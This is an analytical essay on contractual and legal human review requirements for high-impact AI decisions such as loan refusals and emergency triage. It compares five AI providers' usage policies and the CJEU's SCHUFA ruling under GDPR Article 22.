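# Human review requirements for high-impact AI decisions such as loan denials and patient triage

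## What a human review requirement is and why contracts contain one

A human review requirement is a rule that a person with the power to change an AI system's output about an individual must examine that output before or after it takes effect. Data protection law contains such rules, and so do many of the contracts under which companies sell access to AI models. These rules apply to high-impact decisions, meaning those that materially affect someone's health, money, legal rights, work, housing, education or access to services.

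In a hypothetical case, a self-employed plumber asks his bank for $15,000 to replace a van. The bank's lending software passes his form and bank statements to a language model rented from an AI company. The statements show four months with almost no income, and the model recommends refusal. The recommendation appears on a loan officer's screen. The branch's correspondence, which the software does not read, includes a hospital letter that explains the gap and a signed maintenance contract that starts next month. If the loan officer clicks "confirm" without checking the correspondence, the plumber will have his refusal by the afternoon.

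The AI company is the provider. The bank is its customer (EU law says "deployer"), the loan officer is the reviewer, and the plumber is the affected person. Refusing him the loan is an adverse decision, and offering him less than he asked for would be one too. The duty to review is usually in a usage policy, which lists the provider's rules on permitted uses. The main contract makes this policy binding by referring to it. One example is the *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which covers both credit decisions and places in a hospital queue. The plumber is not a party to the contract between the provider and the customer, and he has probably never heard of the provider.

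Review is nominal when it formally takes place but could not realistically change the outcome. The bank has nominal review if the loan officer clicks "confirm" on every file without opening any, or if she reads each file closely but has no authority to overrule the software.

### Before, during or after

The loan officer must review every case before the decision takes effect. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. It gives someone a chance to stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant, but it requires a person's attention for every file.

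A bank could instead let the system issue decisions without prior approval while a person monitors them and steps in when needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this person as on the loop. A credit manager might see on her dashboard that refusals of self-employed applicants doubled overnight, and halt them. She would probably never notice the plumber, whose refusal looks like all the others. On-the-loop monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, and in lending that signal may not exist. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the supervisor's task into monitoring, which means detecting the problem, and intervention, which takes the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or override the system. Anthropic requires this kind of oversight for machinery that could injure someone, which means a qualified individual must be able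 to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. This suits a robot arm because nobody can approve each movement separately.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and checks aggregate performance. Nobody in that arrangement examines outputs about individual people, so it is closer to quality control than to human review.

The bank might also refuse first and review the decision only if the plumber asks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) interprets this as a right that the affected person invokes afterwards, rather than a requirement that a human take part in every decision. Review on request costs little because few people ask for it, but errors go uncorrected when nobody asks.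 If one wrongly refused applicant in ten asks, a reviewer who never misses an error still corrects only a tenth of the wrong refusals. Some harms can no longer be undone by then, as the plumber may already have lost the maintenance contract for lack of a van.

### Why providers put the duty in a contract

Providers mostly explain the duty as a way to catch errors. In its advice to businesses, *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, Anthropic concedes that its safety features "are not failsafe" and calls committed partners "a second line of defense". When it added requirements for high-risk uses in May 2024, it explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and call for specialised expertise.

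Some evidence suggests that human review reduces errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and then garnished wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made with no human involvement were wrong. Of the findings that a person had reviewed, 44 percent were still wrong. The two figures cover different cases, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure how much the reviewers helped.

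A related reason is that only the customer can see the whole case. The provider sees, at most, the text that passes through its model. It does not know about the hospital letter or what the bank does with the recommendation. Crootof and colleagues use the term "situational correction" for a person adjusting a system's output to fit circumstances the system did not account for. Their example is a system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. The physician knows this and can adjust for it. I think this is the best argument for placing the duty on the customer rather than the provider, but it holds only if the reviewer considers information that was not given to the model. A loan officer who sees only the model's recommendation and the statements it was based on can provide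 a second judgment but no new facts.

Contracts also require human review so that a person is accountable for the decision. Anthropic makes the qualified person who reviews an output responsible for its accuracy. This is useful even when the reviewer corrects no errors, because an applicant may reasonably want someone who can give reasons and answer for them. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A loan officer with ninety seconds per file lacks the time, and probably the information too.

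Providers also require review because their customers have legal duties of their own. A provider that sells in dozens of countries cannot track what each bank owes each applicant, so a review clause sets one minimum standard for all of them, including where the law does not address review. But customers can also use a reviewer to avoid legal duties. Crootof and colleagues give two examples. The GDPR places extra obligations on "solely automated" decisions, which gives companies a reason to add a person, although European guidance still counts a decision as automated if the person has no actual influence on it. In the United States, software that supports a health professional who can independently review its reasoning often does not need approval as a medical device. The team behind Sepsis Watch, Duke University's sepsis alert system, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified for this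 exemption.

Providers may also require human review to limit their own liability. This reason is inferred from their incentives, and it is the one they are least likely to advertise. If the plumber sues, the provider can answer that the bank promised a human check. The contract may add an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's losses from claims brought by outsiders. It may also treat a skipped review as a material breach, a failure serious enough to let the other side end the contract. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability distance AI makers from the harm their products cause and make it less likely that injured people recover anything. Crootof and colleagues find the same incentive in liability law generally: as long as blame falls on whoever was involved in the moment, designers gain from having a human there, even one with no effective means of changing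 the decision. A nominal review can therefore serve to limit liability, though it is not enough to correct errors.

### Cost, delay and the moral crumple zone

If the loan officer needs ten minutes per file, a thousand files take 167 hours, about a month of her work. If the bank reviews approvals as well as refusals, applicants with nothing wrong in their files wait too. Crootof and colleagues expect organisations to remove people from the process wherever an algorithm is faster or cheaper and no law addresses the matter. They note that slowness is occasionally a benefit, as in high-frequency trading, but the plumber seems unlikely to gain from a slower decision.

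Another objection is that the reviewer may take the blame for the system's mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which the public blamed an operator who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and so protect the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

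Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging pipe that set off the accident but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

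The loan officer's position is broadly similar. Someone else chose the model, designed her screen and set her daily quota, but her name is on the refusal. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid "scapegoating" that person. Contract wording can reduce or increase this risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy made "your business" responsible for the accuracy of reviewed content, whereas the current version assigns that responsibility to the qualified person. The bank still owes the duty under its contract, but the newer wording makes it easier to blame the employee who reviewed the decision.

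Elish's argument weakens the idea that a signature shows who was in control. She does not clear the operators of blame, as their actions made the accident worse. Her evidence comes from accidents and press coverage, not from credit departments, and it does not establish how many errors a reviewer catches.

### When review reduces errors

Whether review improves decisions depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false reversal rate, *f*, is the share of correct AI outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

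error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review therefore reduces errors only if *e*·*c* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. The table applies this condition to 1,000 decisions, with a reviewer who catches 40 percent of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2 percent of correct ones. The rates are illustrative.

| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
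| Errors the reviewer corrects | 20 | 4 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 19 | 19.8 |
| Errors after review | 49 | 25.8 |

With the weaker AI, a thousand reviews remove one error on balance. With the better AI, the same reviewer more than doubles the number of errors, because she has 990 correct outputs to spoil and only ten wrong ones to fix. She breaks even at an AI error rate of about 4.8 percent. For review to reduce errors, *c* has to be more than 19 times *f* when the AI errs 5 percent of the time, and more than 99 times *f* when it errs 1 percent of the time.

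Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, lowers the catch rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis which found that erroneous advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 percent.

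How far this applies to loan officers is less clear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Where experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy had about 60 percent lower odds than the general public of following the AI when it was wrong on easy identification tasks. Loan officers' knowledge of their job should help, but those with daily quotas also have a reason to hurry.

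The reviewer's catch rate, *c*, will also fall as the AI improves and its errors become rarer, because, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If *c* fell from 40 to 30 percent while the AI was still wrong 5 percent of the time, her 1,000 decisions would end with 54 errors, four more than with no review.

The pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant also rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to work by the economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that the payment grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error probability. In a simplified example, suppose careful reading takes effort worth *k* per file and the reviewer earns a bonus for each error she catches. If the AI errs at rate *e* and she catches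 a share *c* of its errors, she catches *e*·*c* errors per file on average, so the bonus must exceed *k*/(*e*·*c*) to make careful reading worth her effort. At a 40 percent catch rate, that is 50 times *k* when the AI errs 5 percent of the time and 250 times *k* when it errs 1 percent of the time.

People sometimes overrule machines that are right, though these false reversals get less attention. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who had already made a choice seldom changed it when correct AI advice contradicted it. The advice still helped overall, because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, reported in KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues*, includes a case where AI alone was substantially better at spotting fake hotel reviews than AI with a person in the loop.

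The formula counts all errors equally, but some kinds may do much more harm than others. Suppose the bank reviews only refusals. Each error the loan officer corrects is then a wrongful refusal, and each error she adds is a loan the bank should not have made. In the 1 percent column she corrects 4 errors and adds about 20, so review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than five times as much harm as a bad loan. The plumber might well think it does. He bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal, while the bank bears the loss from a bad loan, so they may disagree about whether the review is worthwhile.

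All of this assumes that someone can tell a wrong output from a right one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the true outcome is often unknown or disputed, which makes it hard to establish that a reviewer deferred too much to the system. The problem is especially awkward in lending, because a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. The wrongful refusals that review is supposed to catch are therefore the hardest errors for the bank to count.

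## What five AI providers require, and for which uses

The five providers' rules concern who reviews an output, when, and with what power to change it. None of the providers sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Google's rule is one sentence long, while Anthropic's rules run to well over a thousand words.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current policy on 8 October 2026, and the policy's stated effective date is 12 November. The review requirement applies to any "High-risk AI Recommendation", meaning a recommendation that someone uses Anthropic's products to provide in any of eleven listed areas. The customer must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the individual concerned that AI helped to produce it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, points out that the policy also binds companies that use Claude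 through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

### Who must review, and what counts as review

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with "the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field". If the law requires a licence for the underlying activity, the reviewer must hold one. Nurses generally need a licence to assess patients, so a receptionist could not review a triage ranking, however long they had worked in the emergency department. Many lending jobs need no licence, so a loan officer in one of them qualifies through training or experience alone. Anthropic sets no minimum amount of training or experience, and it does not require reviewers to know about AI, including the kinds of mistake the model tends to make.

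The rule requires review before the customer delivers advice to someone who might rely on it or uses the recommendation to implement a decision. On-the-loop monitoring and review on request therefore don't satisfy it. Spot checks, such as a bank reviewing every tenth loan refusal, also seem to fall short, because the duty applies to each recommendation.

The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation and must review it "meaningfully", a word Anthropic does not define. Anthropic sets no minimum time per file, and the reviewer need not give written reasons or look at anything the model did not see. On a lenient reading, a review is meaningful whenever it could have changed the outcome. That excludes nominal review, but a quick look by an officer who sometimes disagrees would pass. On a stricter reading, the reviewer must form her own view from the evidence. For the plumber's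 loan, that means opening the bank statements and probably the branch's correspondence.

The stricter reading fits the text better. Authority to change the output is already a separate condition, so "meaningfully" would add little if it only meant that the outcome could change. Requiring someone able to evaluate the output would also make little sense if she did not have to evaluate it. However, if the officer works through the whole file herself, the bank saves hardly any time by using the model, and Anthropic could have plainly required a fresh assessment if it wanted one. An officer with ninety seconds per file would probably satisfy only the lenient reading.

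Reviewers can also have formal authority that is hard to use in practice. Suppose the bank lets its officers overrule the model but cuts the bonus of anyone who does so in more than 5 percent of files. The officers still have authority, but the clause doesn't make clear whether they have enough.

The disclosure duty is simpler, requiring only that the bank tell the plumber clearly that it used AI to produce the decision. The bank need not name Anthropic or Claude, or tell him what the model recommended, whether a person agreed, or how to challenge the refusal. Anthropic also doesn't specify when the bank must tell him. A line in the refusal letter would presumably be enough, and so might a line in the application form, which he is less likely to notice.

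### The eleven areas

The entries for legal, medical and financial matters mainly cover advice to an individual, such as what to deduct on a tax return or whether to change the dose of a drug. The other eight cover decisions about someone: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Some of these include routine administration. Setting a worker's shifts counts as employment, and grading an exam that decides graduation counts as education unless the exam is multiple choice.

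Criminal justice is missing from the list because Anthropic bans that use outright. A parole board may not use Claude to suggest whom to release, even if its members review the suggestion carefully.

The credit entry covers approving or denying a loan, mortgage, credit line or similar product, setting its amount, rate or limit, and reducing or closing credit that someone already has. The clause therefore applies if a bank offers a plumber $9,000 instead of $15,000, or later cuts his overdraft. It also covers producing a credit score or creditworthiness assessment that feeds such a decision, so it applies to a firm that only sells scores to lenders. It is less clear whether the reviewer must work for the scoring firm, whose staff can change the score but know nothing about the application, or for the bank, which has the application but usually cannot change the score.

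The entry does not mention debt collection. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic bans abusive collection practices, but it is unclear whether the entry covers an ordinary decision about whether to grant a struggling borrower a payment holiday, because a payment holiday changes the terms of a loan without setting its amount, rate or limit.

Triage appears under two headings. Healthcare access includes "setting triage or waitlist priority", such as with software that orders the patients in a waiting room. It also includes deciding who is eligible for a treatment, service or care programme, and denying or discontinuing one. The medical entry includes interpreting a person's symptoms or test results to triage them, such as with an app that tells someone at home to go to hospital.

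The duties are the same, but they suit the app poorly. A clinician has to review its personal advice before the patient sees it, so the app cannot immediately tell a man with chest pain at 3 a.m. to call an ambulance. It can give him general information, such as that chest pain with sweating may be a sign of a heart attack. This seems a drawback of reviewing all personal advice beforehand, since a false alarm at that hour does much less harm than a delay.

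### Uses outside the clause

Anthropic exempts work that relates to high-risk recommendations but doesn't make them. Its examples include general and educational content, wellness content such as sleep advice, and business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual. It also exempts explanations of decisions a qualified person has already made. A chatbot may therefore explain a loan officer's denial to the applicant without a loan officer checking each reply, provided it doesn't give new advice.

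Anthropic also exempts internal summaries, as long as they are not "the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". The bank could have the model write "four months of near-zero income, no evidence of future work" and leave out the word "refuse". The loan officer would then have to make the decision herself, so the plumber would still get a human decision of some kind. But he might not be told that AI was involved, even though a slanted summary can influence an officer almost as much as a recommendation. A summary that officers always follow comes close to being the final recommendation.

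The exemption for fixed rules matters more for lending. Customers don't need human review when the model carries out a decision a person has already made, or applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" without exercising judgment about the individual. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose income averaged less than $2,000 a month over the last six months. The plumber earned $4,500 in two of those months and nothing in the other four, so his average is $1,500. If the model only does this arithmetic, no one has to review his file.

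One can defend this by arguing that the bank's managers exercised their judgment when they wrote the rule, and that a reviewer who rechecks the arithmetic adds very little. But it means that nobody has to read the plumber's hospital letter. Anthropic is evidently concerned here with the model's judgment, and leaves the harshness of the bank's own rules to the bank and the law.

In practice the line is hard to draw. Someone must decide which deposits count as income, and if the model decides whether $3,000 from the plumber's brother was a wage or a gift, it is exercising judgment about the plumber. A model that enters the plumber's details into a statistical scorecard with fixed weights and passes on the result is applying a fixed algorithm, but it is also producing a credit score, which the credit entry expressly covers. The bank can therefore use the policy's wording to argue for the exemption,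 and Anthropic can use it to argue against.

### Decisions that favour the individual

Where the law permits, Anthropic lets customers act without human review on a recommendation "wholly favorable to the individual" in four situations:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
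- granting or continuing a public benefit or service

A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions needs human review. If someone claims $800 for a broken window, the insurer may pay the full $800 automatically, but a person must review the decision before it pays $780. This gives the insurer some reason to approve small differences in full, because if a review costs $30, paying the whole claim saves it $10.

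The exception removes only the review requirement. Anthropic's own disclosure requirement has no such exception, so the claimant should still learn that AI was involved. The policy makes this slightly unclear by adding that "legal obligations such as disclosure may still apply", which could lead a customer to think that only local law requires disclosure.

Loan approvals are not on the list, so the bank's officers must review even decisions that give applicants exactly what they asked for. Anthropic doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that a loan, unlike an insurance payment or a benefit, must be repaid with interest, and a borrower who cannot repay may end up worse off than one whom the bank refused. Nearly every loan also comes with conditions.

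Job offers, university places and tenancies are also missing from the four exceptions. These are often competitive, so a decision that favours one applicant can shut out another whom no reviewer considered. In triage, moving a patient up the queue likewise disadvantages everyone he passes, and setting priority is not among the exceptions either.

### How the clause changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic initially prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about individuals' eligibility for financial products, jobs or housing, under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 2023. The policy left unclear whether a decision confirmed by a loan officer counted as "automated". It required human review only when businesses gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice, which a qualified professional had to check before it went out. Neither rule seems to have covered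 a hospital that ranked patients for its own nurses.

In June 2024, Anthropic replaced the ban with a review requirement. It moved loan approvals to a list of seven high-risk use cases, which also covered legal matters, healthcare, insurance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published journalism. Banks could now use the model in loan decisions if a professional reviewed them. The requirement also applied to uses that the 2023 text had not mentioned, such as insurance claims. It covered "advice, recommendations, or subjective decisions" that directly affected individuals. The limit to "subjective" decisions looks like an early form of today's exemption for fixed rules.

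A second version from that month left the review clause unchanged and allowed Anthropic to agree on different use restrictions with certain government customers. The policy still allows this. Government agencies decide on public benefits, so they could in principle negotiate a different review requirement for those decisions.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then narrowed the clause, though the company called the change a clarification. From 15 September 2025, the requirements applied only when the model's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. This could exclude the plumber's case for two reasons. The recommendation appeared on a loan officer's screen, and the plumber never saw it. He is also self-employed and wanted the money for a work van, so the bank could have described the loan as one business lending to another.

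The 2026 text applies when the customer advises or decides about a specific individual, and no longer depends on whether that person is a consumer. It therefore covers the plumber, whatever he wants the van for. If he had borrowed through a limited company, the answer would be less certain, because a company is not an individual, but a bank lending to a one-man firm is mostly assessing its owner.

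Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of the policy and notes that the seven categories have become eleven areas. Some of the increase comes from splitting old categories. Credit used to be part of finance, housing shared an entry with employment, and healthcare is now divided into medical advice and access to care. Public benefits are the clearest addition. The education entry is also broader. In 2024 it dealt with testing companies and accreditation agencies, and it now includes a school that suspends a pupil. Rijo also notes that journalism has been removed from the list, so this clause no longer requires a publisher that generates match reports automatically to have a person check them.

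The current entries are narrower than those of 2024 and are limited to particular acts. In 2024, anything "affecting healthcare decisions" was a high-risk use, which might have included software that orders bandages. The disclosure duty has also changed. Businesses previously had to inform their "customers or end users", which arguably left out rejected job applicants. They must now inform the person the decision is about.

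Anthropic says most of the update clarifies existing rules. According to Cornelißen, the company also says the duties for high-risk uses have not changed. But Cornelißen warns product teams that customers and in-house lawyers can now hold them to what the text expressly requires. That warning seems right, because a bank that read "consumer-facing" narrowly in 2025 has much less room to do so now.

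### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It names twelve areas, introduced by "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. Several, including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products, are not among Anthropic's.

The previous version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, from October 2025, referred to "high-stakes decisions". The new wording adds actions, transactions, submissions "and other steps" that materially affect someone. The addition suits AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software instead of only producing text. Suppose a loan officer decides to close a customer's credit line, and an agent then submits the closure and reports it to a credit bureau. Anthropic exempts the agent's part because it carries out a decision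 a person has already made. OpenAI's wording makes the submission a high-stakes action too, so the bank would need to argue that the officer's earlier decision counts as human review of the submission.

OpenAI does not specify who must review a decision, when, or how thoroughly. Its rule on advice is more exact, requiring anyone who builds or offers a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence to involve a licensed professional "appropriately", though that word is also open to wide interpretation.

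OpenAI's terms for individual users have been stricter than this. The 2024 version forbade using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on them. It gave credit and medical decisions as examples and made no exception for human review. A loan officer who pasted the plumber's statements into her personal ChatGPT account and relied on the answer would have broken those terms even if she had checked every line.

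Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, bars automated decisions in high-risk domains that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" if they lack human supervision. Its examples of such domains are employment, healthcare, finance, legal matters, housing, insurance and social welfare. The earlier wording had looked like a complete ban on automated decisions in these fields. When Google rewrote it, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the supervision requirement had always been there. The change resembles Anthropic's move from a ban to a condition, except that Google described its own as a clarification.

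Google's rule does not cover ordinary loan approvals, because the impact has to be detrimental. Its exception for favourable decisions is therefore broader than Anthropic's. The reference to "rights" is a bigger problem. Applicants have a right not to be discriminated against, but in most places they have no right to a loan, so read literally, the rule would not cover many refusals. Google can hardly have intended that, since its list includes finance.

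Version 2.0 of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*, dated 1 April 2025, defines the uses that need human oversight by their consequences rather than by sector. Customers may not let an application make decisions or take actions "without appropriate human oversight" if it may have a consequential impact on someone's legal position, finances, life opportunities, employment opportunities or human rights. The same applies if it may cause physical or psychological harm. This approach avoids gaps between sectors, so it plainly covers the struggling borrower's payment holiday. But the customer has to judge which impacts are consequential and what oversight is appropriate.

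Microsoft requires systems that act with little or no human intervention to have controls that let people monitor decisions, detect anomalies and intervene, "especially" where a sensitive or irreversible action may do harm. It therefore accepts on-the-loop monitoring in at least some cases where Anthropic would require a person to approve each recommendation. Microsoft also prohibits customers from leading people to believe that a human made a decision that the AI made.

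Amazon Web Services, which runs Bedrock, issued its *Responsible AI Policy* in 2023 and may have revised it since. The 2023 text requires customers who use its AI services for "consequential decisions" to evaluate the risks and provide appropriate human oversight, testing and other safeguards. Its examples include medical diagnosis, housing, government benefits, hiring, education and access to credit. Customers also agree to give Amazon information about their compliance when it asks. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock must satisfy both companies' policies, so it has to follow Anthropic's stricter rule. If the bank switches to another company's model on Bedrock, the review requirement may be much looser.

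| Provider | Areas named | Standard of review | Who must review | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eleven, each with specific acts | Meaningful review of each recommendation before use, with authority to change it | Person with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | Related work such as summaries and fixed rules; four kinds of wholly favourable decision; tailored government contracts |
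| OpenAI | Twelve, open list | "Human review" | Not specified, except a licensed professional for advice that requires a licence | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Google | Seven, as examples | "Human supervision" | Not specified | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes; substantial public benefit that outweighs the harm |
| Microsoft | None; lists consequences instead | "Appropriate human oversight" | Not specified | None for decisions about individuals |
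| Amazon (2023 text) | Examples of consequential decisions | Appropriate human oversight, after a risk evaluation | Not specified | None stated |

### A loan refusal under the five texts

Suppose the loan officer spends ninety seconds on the plumber's file. She reads the model's recommendation, glances at the statements, sees the four empty months and clicks "confirm" without reading the hospital letter or the maintenance contract in the correspondence folder. She could have overruled the model, as she did twice last week.

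Anthropic's clause clearly applies, and the bank meets most of it. The officer is qualified, has authority, and acted before the refusal went out. Whether the bank meets the rest depends on what "meaningfully" requires. Her review satisfies the lenient reading, because she looked at some of the evidence and might have decided differently. But she did not look at the documents that would have changed her mind, and it is unclear from the clause whether she had to.

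The other four texts don't use the word "meaningful" in the rule that governs the refusal, which makes the bank's position easier. OpenAI requires a person to review the refusal, and one did. Google requires human supervision of automated decisions, and the reviewer provided it if the refusal still counts as automated after she confirmed it. Under Microsoft's and Amazon's rules, the bank must be able to defend a ninety-second review as appropriate. It could point out that the plumber can apply again, and he could reply that the maintenance contract starts next month and cannot be postponed. Microsoft's code separately lists "meaningful human oversight" among the extra measures that customers must take "as appropriate", which leaves the customer to judge what is appropriate.

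Two of the texts also prohibit some uses even with human review, and these prohibitions could cover some lending. Microsoft prohibits "predictive profiling" that would lead to unfavourable treatment of certain persons. Credit assessment predicts who will repay and treats the others unfavourably, so a literal reading comes close to banning it. OpenAI likewise prohibits evaluating people on the basis of their social behaviour or personal traits, and includes profiling among its examples. A record of income is probably not a personal trait, but a model that draws conclusions from the plumber's spending on alcohol or gambling is harder to defend. Both companies list credit or financial position among the matters for which human review or oversight suffices, so neither can mean to forbid all lending decisions, but it is unclear which ones they would forbid.

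If a bank sends out loan refusals automatically, with no loan officer and only a credit manager watching the totals, it fails Anthropic's test because nobody reviews each recommendation before the bank acts on it. It probably fails OpenAI's too, though a lawyer could argue that studying the totals counts as reviewing the automation. It may well pass Google's, since supervision can ordinarily mean watching a process and stopping it when something looks wrong. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording could support either answer.

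### A triage ranking under the five texts

A model ranks forty patients waiting in an emergency department, using their vital signs and the nurses' notes, and updates the ranking every ten minutes. A woman with nausea and an aching jaw is having a heart attack, but the model has misclassified it as a stomach complaint and ranked her thirty-first. The triage nurse calls the patient at the top of the list.

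Anthropic expressly names triage priority, and the nurse is qualified and licensed, but it is much less clear what she has to review than it was for the loan. Each update sets forty positions, or 240 an hour, so she would have fifteen seconds to review each one if she did nothing else. Leaving the woman in her chair implements the ranking, just as calling a patient does. The hospital could argue that only calling a patient counts, so the nurse need only consider whether that patient should go next. But the dangerous errors are near the bottom of the list, where a nurse who calls patients from the top has no reason to look.

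The exemption for fixed formulas might remove the duty altogether. Many hospitals use scores that add up points for measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Adding the points requires no judgment, but the exemption no longer applies if the model is also used to interpret and weigh a note such as "looks grey, says she's fine". The hospital must also tell patients that it uses AI to rank them. A notice on the waiting-room wall might be clear enough, though perhaps not for someone in severe pain.

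Under OpenAI's policy, the ranking needs human review because it materially affects patients' safety in a medical area. The wording doesn't specify whether a nurse who sees the list has reviewed all of it or only the names she acted on. Google's policy names healthcare but requires an impact on "individual rights", so it may not cover a dangerously long wait, which harms the woman's health but may not infringe a right. If the policy does apply, a charge nurse who watches the room probably provides supervision, although she may never notice this patient.

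Microsoft's code applies more clearly to the triage case than to the loan. A wrong ranking may cause physical harm, so the rule covers it without any need to show that it affects someone's rights or belongs to a particular sector. Death is also irreversible, and Microsoft's rules for autonomous systems give special weight to irreversible actions. A hospital would therefore find it harder than a bank to defend passive monitoring as "appropriate". Amazon's 2023 text leads to a similar result, because it counts decisions that affect a person's health or safety as consequential. Its requirement to evaluate risks beforehand may help the woman more than its wording on oversight. A hospital that tested the ranking on past patients could discover that the model misses heart attacks without chest pain, and have a nurse check everyone with symptoms of such an attack, whatever their place in the queue.

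## The SCHUFA credit score: when a person signs but the score decides

In the European Union, a bank that refuses the plumber's loan must comply with data protection law as well as its provider's usage policy. The leading case on how much human involvement that law requires began when a German lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as that group has.

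OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), more than five years after her complaint.

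### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them "similarly significantly". The CJEU read this as a prohibition in principle, so a company can infringe it even if the affected person never objects.

A company may still decide automatically if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. EU law therefore requires human involvement before the decision by default, but under these two exceptions it allows review on request instead. Anthropic's policy has no exception for consent, so a bank using Claude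 would have to review the plumber's file even if he had agreed to an automated decision.

The rules are stricter for health data. An automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. This affects almost any automated triage, and it gives the bank a reason to keep the plumber's hospital letter out of its software.

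### Why the lender's signature did not settle the matter

If SCHUFA's position had been correct, Article 22 would have had a large gap. SCHUFA's work was automated, but it said it made no decisions. The lender, which did make them, could have had an employee sign each refusal and then argued that its decisions were not solely automated. OQ would then have had no protection under Article 22 against either company, even if nobody had thought about her application.

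The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It reasoned that the GDPR uses "decision" broadly, for any act that significantly affects someone, and that this can include calculating the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment does not mention whether an employee approved OQ's refusal, but on this reasoning an employee's signature would not have helped SCHUFA if it merely confirmed what the score had determined.

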